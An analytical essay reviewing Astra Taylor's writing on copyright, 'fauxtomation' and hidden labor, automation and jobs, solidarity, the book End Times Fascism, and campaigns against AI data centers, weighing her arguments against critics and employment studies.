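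Taylor wants to reform copyright rather than abolish it, because she sees it as a protection for people's labor. American copyright can last for seventy years after an author's death, and she argues that such long terms encourage big companies to buy up old work instead of paying for anything new. But an independent filmmaker without a university job can't give her film away if she still has to pay for it. Taylor noticed that some left-wing theorists made the same mistake as the technology companies. In the Eurozine interview, she says that Michael Hardt, one of the philosophers in *Examined Life*, and his co-author Antonio Negri write about the free flow of information in almost the same language as some Silicon Valley boosters.

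Her experience is also a limitation, because most people who post things online aren't trying to earn a living from them. The legal scholar Tim Wu (2014) made this his main objection in *Content and its discontents*, his review for *The New York Times*. He found Taylor's critique forceful, partly because she didn't dismiss amateurs as untalented. But he wrote that the average Instagram user may not feel particularly exploited, and that people who make things for fun hurt professional incomes as much as Google and Facebook do. He also thought she had left out the audience, for whom good work had never been cheaper or easier to find.

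Wu is right about the amateurs, so breaking up the big companies wouldn't be enough. Even if no platform took a cut, a professional photographer would still be competing with millions of people who give their pictures away. His point about audiences is weaker, because much of what they can now get cheaply was made under the old system or at somebody's loss. Baltimore's readers, for example, had excellent free reporting for about a year.

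Wu ended by challenging the technology companies to pay for culture themselves. In the closing passage, reprinted in The Living Library's *The People's Platform*, he notes that the investigative newsroom ProPublica had won two Pulitzer Prizes on a budget of just over $10 million a year, a tiny sum for much of Silicon Valley. That makes the cost look manageable, but it leaves the decision with the companies. Wu has since written *The Age of Extraction* (2025), about how platforms dominate markets and extract value from them. Kim (2026) reviews it in *Tim Wu, The Age of Extraction*.

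### What she wanted done

Taylor favors regulating internet companies, but she dislikes the phrase "regulation of the internet" and prefers to name particular things to regulate. She wants net neutrality, which stops internet providers from slowing some traffic or charging extra to speed it up, and limits on the data companies may collect. She would tax advertising and spend more public money on the arts and broadcasting. She would also bar companies that carry culture from producing it, much as the Glass–Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from investment banking in the United States.

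In conversation with Lovink, she also proposed unions for warehouse workers and people who do piecemeal jobs through apps, cooperatively owned distribution networks, and publicly funded social media. Her model was the public library, which already exists and people love. When Lovink asked why she didn't demand the impossible, she replied that American readers would probably think she already was. She also admitted that she wasn't sure anyone could yet picture a true people's platform.

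She also told him that she liked crowdfunding, citing the Rolling Jubilee as an example, but thought people were putting too much hope in it. Everyone who needs money has to cultivate and then tap their own circle of friends, which she called terribly inefficient and personally exhausting. She wanted permanent institutions to pay for culture. Later that year, the debt campaign also moved away from donations.

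Bickerton found these demands disappointingly limited after such a severe diagnosis. Taylor doesn't propose nationalizing anything, and she dismisses free software, whose code anyone may inspect and change, as the "freedom to tinker." Bickerton makes a good argument in reply. Most people will never read the code, but they benefit when others can, because it is then much harder for a company or government to hide a way of spying on them. Taylor cares about surveillance, so she had reason to take this argument more seriously. But free software wouldn't fund reporters' salaries, which was the problem she had set out to solve.

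### *The Automation Charade* (2018)

In *The People's Platform* (2014), Taylor wrote that free culture, like cheap food, has hidden costs. She made a similar argument about machines in *The Automation Charade* (2018), an essay for the technology magazine *Logic*. Its first example is the fast-food workers who went on strike across the United States in 2013 for $15 an hour. The Employment Policies Institute, a conservative think tank, took out a full-page advertisement in *The Wall Street Journal* warning that higher wages would lead restaurants to automate. Ed Rensi, a former head of McDonald's, gave much the same warning, and when the chain introduced touchscreen ordering he announced that he had been right.

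Taylor watched the company's video of the new screens and thought it showed very little automation. Customers typed in their own orders, for free, while employees hovered nearby and brought food to the tables. She proposed calling this "fauxtomation." Pioneer Works' *The New Mechanical Turks* quotes her definition, in which fauxtomation hides human labor to maintain "the illusion that machines are smarter than they are."

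That definition doesn't fit the touchscreens well, since customers know they are doing the typing themselves. Taylor uses the same word for apparently automatic systems that depend on paid workers whom the public never sees and for systems that hand the work to customers or families, who do it for nothing. She also claims that employers describe automation as inevitable to make workers accept less. Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

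Taylor takes her idea of unpaid work from socialist feminism. In the 1970s feminists including Silvia Federici, who later appeared in *What Is Democracy?*, demanded wages for housework. They argued that employers depend on somebody cooking, cleaning and raising children so that workers can do their jobs, yet pay nothing for it. Taylor concludes from this that a job is distinct from the work it involves, so a machine can eliminate the job and leave somebody else with the work.

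Her historical example is the household appliance. Electric irons and vacuum cleaners did what the advertisements claimed, but the historian Ruth Cowan found in *More Work for Mother* that they added to women's daily chores instead of giving them free time. People began to expect cleaner homes, and housework became more solitary and more exclusively women's work.

### Hidden workers

Taylor's main example of hidden paid labor is content moderation. In *The Automation Charade* she describes *The Moderators*, a 2017 documentary by Adrian Chen and Ciarán Cassidy about people who screen what others post. Hundreds of thousands of moderators look at beheadings, rape and animal torture so that other users don't have to. Many work in India or the Philippines for low pay. Users tend to assume that an algorithm keeps their feeds clean.

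Later cases support her. Presto Automation sold American restaurant chains an AI system that took drive-through orders, but off-site workers completed more than 70 percent of them, according to *How robot drive thrus scare and exploit fast food workers* (2024), which draws on reporting by The Verge. In October 2024, Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots served cocktails at a company party. *AI's AURA* (Vora and Atanasoski, 2026) treats the event as an enactment of an old industrial dream. Within days, news reports revealed that people had helped control the robots remotely. Cordite Poetry Review describes a startup, Watney Robotics, that hires people in poorer countries to operate laundry-folding robots around the clock.

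Companies can defend their use of hidden workers as a temporary stage. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program, says in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* that some firms seem to see these workers as an interim step until the technology improves. She also says the practice inflates the value of what the firms sell, so she isn't endorsing it. But the hidden work will have been temporary if the technology does improve.

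Running a machine also differs from training one. If someone in another country steers a laundry robot, each hour of folding still takes about an hour of human work, and the company saves money mainly by paying a lower wage. Companies that build language models also pay people to write and rate answers, but the model can then use what it learned from them millions of times. *The Hidden Human Labor Behind AI*, published by In These Times, also counts the books, articles and paintings used in training as hidden labor, often taken without pay or consent. Taylor made a similar complaint in 2014. This is a good reason to pay the people who made those works, but it doesn't show that the machine is a fake.

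Taylor's essay doesn't distinguish between software that relies on hidden workers and software that can't do the job, and this part of it has aged badly. In 2018 hidden workers were often a sign that the software couldn't do the job. Today a model can depend on a great deal of badly paid human work and still do the job itself. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR reported a length of about an hour for the best model and found that it had been doubling roughly every seven months. The tests are mostly software tasks with answers that researchers can check, and the models write the code themselves, without hidden workers. The results are weaker evidence about what models can do in nursing or cleaning.

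### Work passed to customers

Both Rensi and Taylor were partly wrong about the effects of touchscreens. A CNN report summarized in Slashdot's *Do Self-Service Kiosks Actually Increase Employment at Fast-Food Restaurants?* found in 2024 that the kiosks had added work in the kitchen instead of eliminating jobs. Customers ordered more food because the kiosks always suggested extras, such as a milkshake. Staff moved from the register to the kitchen and the dining area.

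Taylor was right that the work hadn't disappeared. But she accepted Rensi's claim that restaurants were replacing paid staff with unpaid customers, and on this evidence they mostly gave the staff other work. Customers also do little unpaid work. Someone who taps in an order would otherwise have said it to a cashier, whereas the women in Cowan's history did hours of unpaid work every day. Cowan's example supports Taylor's argument much better than McDonald's does.

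### The threat of replacement

Taylor acknowledges that machines replace people. In the essay's closing argument, reproduced in e-flux's *The Rise of the Robots Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, she says that machine learning puts a new range of jobs at risk and that digital photography had decimated Kodak. She even overstates automation's effect when she says that cash machines made countless bank tellers obsolete. The economist James Bessen has shown that the number of American tellers rose slightly in the decades after banks installed the machines, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them.

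Taylor doubted both that mass unemployment was coming and that nobody could do anything about it. The first studies of AI's effect on employment mostly support her. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) found that overall employment in the United States had continued to grow, but it also found a relative decline of 13 percent in the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. That pattern may not hold everywhere. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found that AI chatbots had essentially no effect on earnings or working hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark.

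A decline of 13 percent is still serious for people starting out, and nothing in Taylor's essay would lead you to expect it. The fast-food strikers she wrote about were threatened with replacement by machines that barely worked, but a young programmer in 2026 is up against machines that do, and may never get a first job, let alone be in a position to strike. The studies also cover only the first few years of a fast-improving technology, so they can't rule out mass unemployment later.

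Politicians as well as employers talked about automation as inevitable. Aaron Benanav, in *Automation and the Future of Work*, quotes Barack Obama warning about "the relentless pace of automation," and Robert Reich, Bill Clinton's labor secretary, saying that job losses would force people to take a universal basic income seriously. Reich was using the prediction to argue for giving people more, and Taylor recommends something similar. She says that when pundits predict a robot takeover, the left should call for collective ownership of the robots.

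Taylor also does not show that the threats worked. The advertisement and Rensi's remarks prove that people made them, but she gives no evidence that they lowered wages. California raised its minimum wage for most fast-food workers to $20 in 2024, well above what the strikers had asked for. The threat may have done more harm in places without a strong campaign, especially to workers whose debts made it hard to risk losing a paycheck.

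The threat of automation is more believable now. The journalist Brian Merchant, a critic of the AI industry, says in a Carnegie Endowment discussion that corporate managers are using AI as an automation tool. This complicates one of Taylor's remedies, which is to keep challenging the rhetoric and call out fauxtomation wherever it appears. That helps when an employer overstates what its software can do, as Presto's customers might have done without knowing it, but it is poor advice for someone whose employer already has software that can do most of the job.

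Federici's answer has the same weakness. When someone asked her what people would do when automation left them with no productive work, she rejected the premise: "Don't let them make you think that you are disposable." Taylor concludes that ordinary people are more powerful than they have been led to believe, because the economy would collapse without them. This is plainly true of those who raise children or care for the sick. But a translator or a junior programmer has that power only while the employer can't get the work done another way, however much the worker deserves to be paid.

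Taylor also wants a federal job guarantee, a shorter working week, benefits that don't require a job, and "Wages for All Work," her update of the 1970s slogan. These demands don't depend on automation being fake. They would matter more if machines could do most jobs, although the government would then have to find guaranteed jobs that people still wanted other people to do. She also insists that "robots are taking our jobs" is wrong, because owners decide which machines to buy and what to do with the savings. *The Future Is Rosie?* (Riek and Irani, 2025) likewise criticizes arguments for automation that leave people feeling powerless to influence it. The Resolution Foundation's *We are not machines* gives the example of Swedish mine workers who negotiated how automation would enter their workplace.

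## Insecurity, solidarity and the politics of AI, 2023–2026

In her 2023 Massey Lectures, published as *The Age of Insecurity*, Taylor tried to explain why people at almost every income feel insecure. Some of this insecurity is existential, because everyone ages, gets ill and depends on other people. The rest is manufactured by economic and political arrangements, and somebody usually profits from it. For example, a worker who would lose her health insurance along with her job has good reason not to ask for a raise.

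One of Taylor's examples is the English commons. In 1217, two years after Magna Carta protected the barons, the Charter of the Forest gave free men rights to graze animals and gather firewood in the royal forests. Over the following centuries landowners enclosed much of the country's common land, and people who had partly lived off it had to work for wages instead. This added to the insecurity that comes with being mortal, because they could no longer fall back on that land when work ran out.

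Commoners still starved when harvests failed from 1315 to 1317, so shared land gave them only limited protection. The distinction between existential and manufactured insecurity is also harder to apply elsewhere. Cancer is existential and the hospital bill is manufactured, but people disagree about how much treatment a country could afford to give everyone. "Manufactured" also suggests intent. Landowners did intend to enclose the land, but a recession can leave people just as insecure without anyone planning it.

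In 2025 Taylor used the same idea to explain the appeal of the far right. She told the organizer Kelly Hayes, in *Traitors to the Earth*, that insecure people may join a movement if an organizer reaches them first. If they hear only far-right videos that claim to explain their suffering, she said, they will probably go in that direction.

### Transformative solidarity

*Solidarity*, which Taylor wrote with Leah Hunt-Hendrix, is about how to build that kind of movement. Hunt-Hendrix, a granddaughter of the Texas oil billionaire H. L. Hunt, helped found Solidaire, a network of donors who fund social movements. She and Taylor don't think solidarity is good in itself. They distinguish reactionary solidarity, which holds a group together against outsiders, from transformative solidarity, which reaches across differences to change social conditions. Members of a union that strikes to keep immigrants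 out of a trade may be as loyal to each other as members of a union that signs immigrants up, but only the second union's solidarity is transformative.

Taylor saw closed solidarity in JD Vance's talk of "ordered love," which she took to mean that people needn't care much about anyone beyond their family, neighbors and nation. Putting your family first doesn't have to hurt anyone else, so Vance's principle is reactionary only if he uses it to justify harm to outsiders. Taylor told Hayes that a couple of years earlier she would have said empathy wasn't enough, but now that Elon Musk and some Christian writers are attacking it, she defends it as a doorway to solidarity.

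Hunt-Hendrix and Taylor criticize philanthropy because it lets people who got rich in an unequal economy decide which of its harms to relieve. They want donors to support organizers over many years and let the organizers choose how to spend the money. That would help, but a donor who gives up control of a grant can still refuse to renew it. Membership dues would avoid this problem, although a union of people in debt can't raise much from dues.

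### End times fascism

In April 2025 *The Guardian* published "The rise of end times fascism," by Taylor and the Canadian journalist Naomi Klein. Klein's book *The Shock Doctrine* (2007) was about governments that exploit disasters to push through pro-corporate policies. In a passage of the essay quoted in CUNY TV's *Naomi Klein & Astra Taylor* (2025), Taylor and Klein went further, writing that right-wing leaders and their rich allies were also "provoking, planning and seeking to profit off apocalypse." Klein said on the podcast Computer Says Maybe that they turned the essay, of about 6,000 words, into a book unusually fast because they wanted to intervene in the midterm elections. The book came out on September 15, 2026.

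The book describes an alliance of three groups, which Taylor summarized in The Intercept's *Apocalypse Now* (2026). Religious fundamentalists want to hasten Armageddon so that Jesus will return. Tech accelerationists are excited by a superintelligence taking over. Ethnonationalists see immigration as a threat to their existence, so they fortify the border and hoard resources. In this account, each group expects the shared world to collapse, speeds up the collapse, and plans to save only its own members, whether in heaven, in a private bunker or inside a fortified nation.

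The evidence that they all expect a collapse is uneven. Taylor told Hayes that the people in the Trump administration aren't climate denialists and are knowingly making things worse. But Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that climate change was a con job. He may not have meant it, but Taylor would need to show that.

The groups also hasten catastrophe in different senses. A Christian Zionist who lobbies for war in the Middle East to fulfil a prophecy wants the catastrophe, while an ethnonationalist usually thinks that closing the border will prevent one. In *Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor*, an interview with Irfan and Ferber, Klein answers that ethnonationalists treat the nation as a lifeboat, expelling outsiders and bringing in supplies instead of dealing with poverty, climate change and war. That makes them selfish and perhaps reckless, but it doesn't show that they want a catastrophe.

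Lee (2026), in *Can We Survive Naomi Klein's Depiction of 'End Times Fascism'?*, made a similar complaint. She thought the authors struggled to connect the book's sections, and that the one on anti-immigrant movements was less connected to the end-times agenda than the one on AI. She also said they failed to tie these groups to Trump and the top of the government, which left it unclear whom people should resist.

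Taylor partly concedes the first point by calling the alliance "uneasy" and the far right "fractious." Lee's complaint about Trump is less fair. Scott (2026) reports in *End Times Fascism and the Fight for the Living World*, a review for a British environmental think tank, that one chapter describes in detail how the investor Peter Thiel and his protégé Vance brought Trump together with the technology and fossil fuel industries. That connects the technologists to the government, but it does little to support the link between anti-immigrant politics and the end of the world.

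Other reviewers were more positive. NPR's *'End Times Fascism' looks at supremacist groups uniting around end-of-the-world ideas* (2026) called the book brilliant. In *End Times Fascism*, a review for the left-wing magazine *Red Pepper*, White (2026) found the introduction far-fetched in places, even paranoid, but thought the research in later chapters supported it.

### The word "fascism"

David Marchese interviewed Klein and Taylor for *The New York Times*. According to Pothast's *The end times will continue (until morale improves)* (2026), Marchese spent most of the time asking whether talk of fascism would alienate the people they needed to convince. Pothast replies that fixating on the term is a way of avoiding the book. That may be true of the broadcaster Piers Morgan, who argued with Klein about the word without having read the book, but it doesn't answer Marchese, because an accurate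 word can still put people off. Taylor has particular reason to care about this, having said in The Fire These Times' *The Rise of End Times Fascism* (2025) that the left needs to "grow the tent" beyond people who already agree with it.

Klein and Taylor mostly defend the word "fascism" as accurate. They write that many scholars of authoritarianism now take it for granted that this is fascism, at least in its early stages. Klein made a better argument to Irfan and Ferber, saying that fascism develops in stages and that it is too late if people wait until it has taken over a society. In the same interview, Taylor pointed to immigration agents snatching people off the streets, the merging of corporate and state power, and hatred of the left and of labor unions.

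Their account of what is new about this fascism makes the label harder to justify. Klein told Democracy Now! in May 2025 that the fascists of the 1930s and 1940s had a "horizon," whereas today's are betting against the future. The historian Roger Griffin defines fascism by its promise of national rebirth, so by his definition a movement without that promise wouldn't be fascist.

But Trump does make that promise. He began his second inaugural address by announcing a golden age. Taylor calls such rhetoric a remix of the past, which could equally describe Mussolini's fondness for ancient Rome. Klein told The Intercept that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promises a utopia, and that all these groups tell a story in which a golden city rises out of the worst things possible. These promises make today's far right look more like the old fascists than Taylor and Klein say, which supports their use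 of the word "fascism" but weakens their claim that this version is new.

### AI in the alliance

Lee found the thesis best supported on AI. In the passages that Scott quotes, Klein and Taylor argue that technology companies planned to replace human labor on a scale that would provoke more resistance than they had ever faced, and so needed a government willing to override the public and remove regulations. Thiel and Vance's side pitched the plan to Trump as a way to beat China. It had the added appeal that data centers would burn huge amounts of gas and coal, which would please his fossil fuel donors.

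Klein and Taylor's *End Times Fascism* (2026) treats "job-consuming AI" and climate change as the main ways the people it criticizes are making the world unlivable. In an interview, *Astra Taylor on Big Tech, Fascism and Reclaiming Democratic Power* (Taylor and Desikan 2026), Taylor calls AI a "threat multiplier" and lists it beside climate catastrophe, inequality and war. She says the money promised by the AI boom ultimately explains why technology leaders sided with Trump. If so, their beliefs about the end of the world matter less than the book's title implies, because investors without those beliefs would have had the same reason to want fewer regulations.

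As an example of the quasi-religious side, Taylor told Hayes that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had testified to Congress that the AI industry needed to triple its energy use because it was building something higher than humanity. Her paraphrase leaves unclear whether Schmidt wanted AI to replace people or only to be smarter than them. Musk's description of humanity as a "biological bootloader" for AI, which Hayes raised in the same conversation, is a better example.

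### Warnings of catastrophe

Taylor told Alvarez (2026), in *'They will cause Armageddon unless we stop them'*, that today's fascism looks like technology executives saying there is a 10 percent or 25 percent chance that their tools will destroy humanity. She didn't name the executives. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, but that covers more than extinction.

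Taylor uses these estimates as evidence against the people who give them, because they see the danger and keep building AI. This is a serious charge against a chief executive. An executive might reply that somebody less careful would build it anyway, but one who only wanted the money would also say this.

The charge doesn't apply to people who warn about AI in order to stop it. The Intercept opened its interview with a clip of Jacob Coxon saying he truly believed that AI could kill us all in less than a decade. Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic in protest, as the Center for AI Safety reported in September 2026. He could agree with an accelerationist who hopes for a digital successor to humanity about how likely extinction is, and still want the opposite outcome.

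Taylor's definition of the tech accelerationists excludes Coxon, since he doesn't want to speed anything up. But she doesn't seem to have explicitly distinguished the two camps in her interviews. Hayes described longtermism and effective accelerationism together as "tech cults," although longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, include many people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. Taylor said Hayes was exactly right and didn't mention the difference, but she may have been agreeing with Hayes's wider point about loneliness and faith.

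It is also unclear how likely Taylor thinks extinction is. Kirkus Reviews (2026) quotes the book's description of AI as a "giant human elimination machine." She used a similar phrase in Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance* in May 2026, and explained that AI was automating work and also impersonating people, trying to become their best friend and companion. So she was using the language of extinction to describe people losing their jobs and relationships to machines, which is a real worry but a very different one from Coxon's.

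The book's remedies make the missing distinction a bigger problem. White lists a moratorium on data centers, international agreements against the spread of dangerous AI, and a cap on wealth. People who fear extinction have been asking for much the same controls on AI, so they could be useful allies for Taylor, even if they have no interest in capping wealth.

### The fight over data centers

In May 2026 Taylor and Saul Levin argued in *The Guardian* that local campaigns against AI data centers are really about democracy. In The New Republic's *Transcript* of a June interview, Taylor said that data centers aren't inherently bad and have stored people's data for decades. But she said AI was "veering towards inherently bad" under the present economic model, because nobody can separate the technology from the economics.

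Taylor's complaints about the new data centers are mostly practical. She told Democracy Now! that Musk's first supercomputer in Memphis uses enough energy for almost 300,000 homes, that his second uses enough for 2 million, and that polluting gas turbines supply power. Factories used to bring jobs along with pollution, but a data center may employ only 30 to 100 people. Companies also build without residents' knowledge or consent, according to The New Republic's *Opposing Data Centers Can Save Democracy*.

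Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who is investing in an enormous data center in Utah, said that developers can cool turbines with air instead of water and get some of their power from solar, wind and batteries. He claimed that more than 90 percent of the protesters didn't live in the area. Taylor called that figure absurd, and a Gallup poll released that day found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centers near them. She agreed that companies could run the centers on renewable energy, but said they weren't doing so because they were racing each other.

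The better objection came from Holly Buck, an environmental scholar who wants governments to regulate AI as a public utility. In Jacobin, she called a moratorium a strategic blunder for the left. She argued that companies would move the pollution to places with weaker governments and cheaper labor, and that wealth would probably become more concentrated. She has a point about wealth, because a ban on new data centers makes the existing ones more valuable, and the largest technology companies own many of those.

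Taylor replied to Democracy Now! that she also likes the idea of democratic control, but that ordinary people need leverage to get it. A data center gives them a local "chokepoint" where neighbors of different political parties can meet and say no. Unlike the debtors she has organized, everyone near a proposed data center has the same opponent and can attend the same hearing. By May, more than 100 communities in 12 states had passed local moratoriums, according to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

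That is a good answer to the charge that the campaign is a dead end, but it doesn't address where the pollution goes. If one county refuses, the developer can try the next, and a national ban would push some construction abroad. An international agreement could stop that, but White thought the book needed more on the diplomacy this would take.

Taylor also disagrees with Buck about how much AI people should want. She doubts that it belongs in schools or should manage workers, and she thinks democratic control includes the right to refuse it. Regulating the industry wouldn't settle this disagreement, because Buck's public utility could still put AI in every classroom.

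Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, worry that a focus on data centers hides the larger problem of AI companies' power. They weren't writing about Taylor, who sees local fights over data centers as a way to start addressing that problem. She hopes these fights will push Democrats to propose regulation, green energy requirements and a job guarantee. The risk is that residents will win cleaner turbines or lower electricity bills and then stop campaigning.

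Her point about economics also has limits. Competition for profit explains why companies build quickly and burn gas to do it. But a model owned by the public could still do a translator's job, and if a very capable system were hard to control, a government laboratory would have that problem too.

### What changed after 2018

In 2018, when she coined "fauxtomation," Taylor doubted that mass unemployment was coming. By 2026 she was calling AI a "human job elimination machine." She doesn't seem to have explained the change. In the June interview, she said she had been making the same point since *The People's Platform* in 2014, and called the AI boom "the same movie but just on steroids."

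Taylor's views on ownership have been consistent. In 2014, 2018 and 2026, she argued that companies' interests shape what technology does to people, and that nobody has to accept this as inevitable. The newer phrase may describe a company's aim to replace most workers rather than predict that it will succeed. To support the phrase, she cited OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, which refers to autonomous systems that can do human work.

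But Taylor's advice has changed a great deal since 2018, when she wanted people to challenge employers' exaggerated claims about automation. Now she takes the AI industry's stated aims seriously and asks people to stop the construction of data centers. If AI were still mostly fauxtomation, the companies' plans to replace human labor would fail on their own, and the case against data centers would rest only on pollution, noise and electricity bills.

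The simplest explanation is that the machines got much better. Taylor could say so without changing much of her argument, because she never claimed that machines couldn't replace people.
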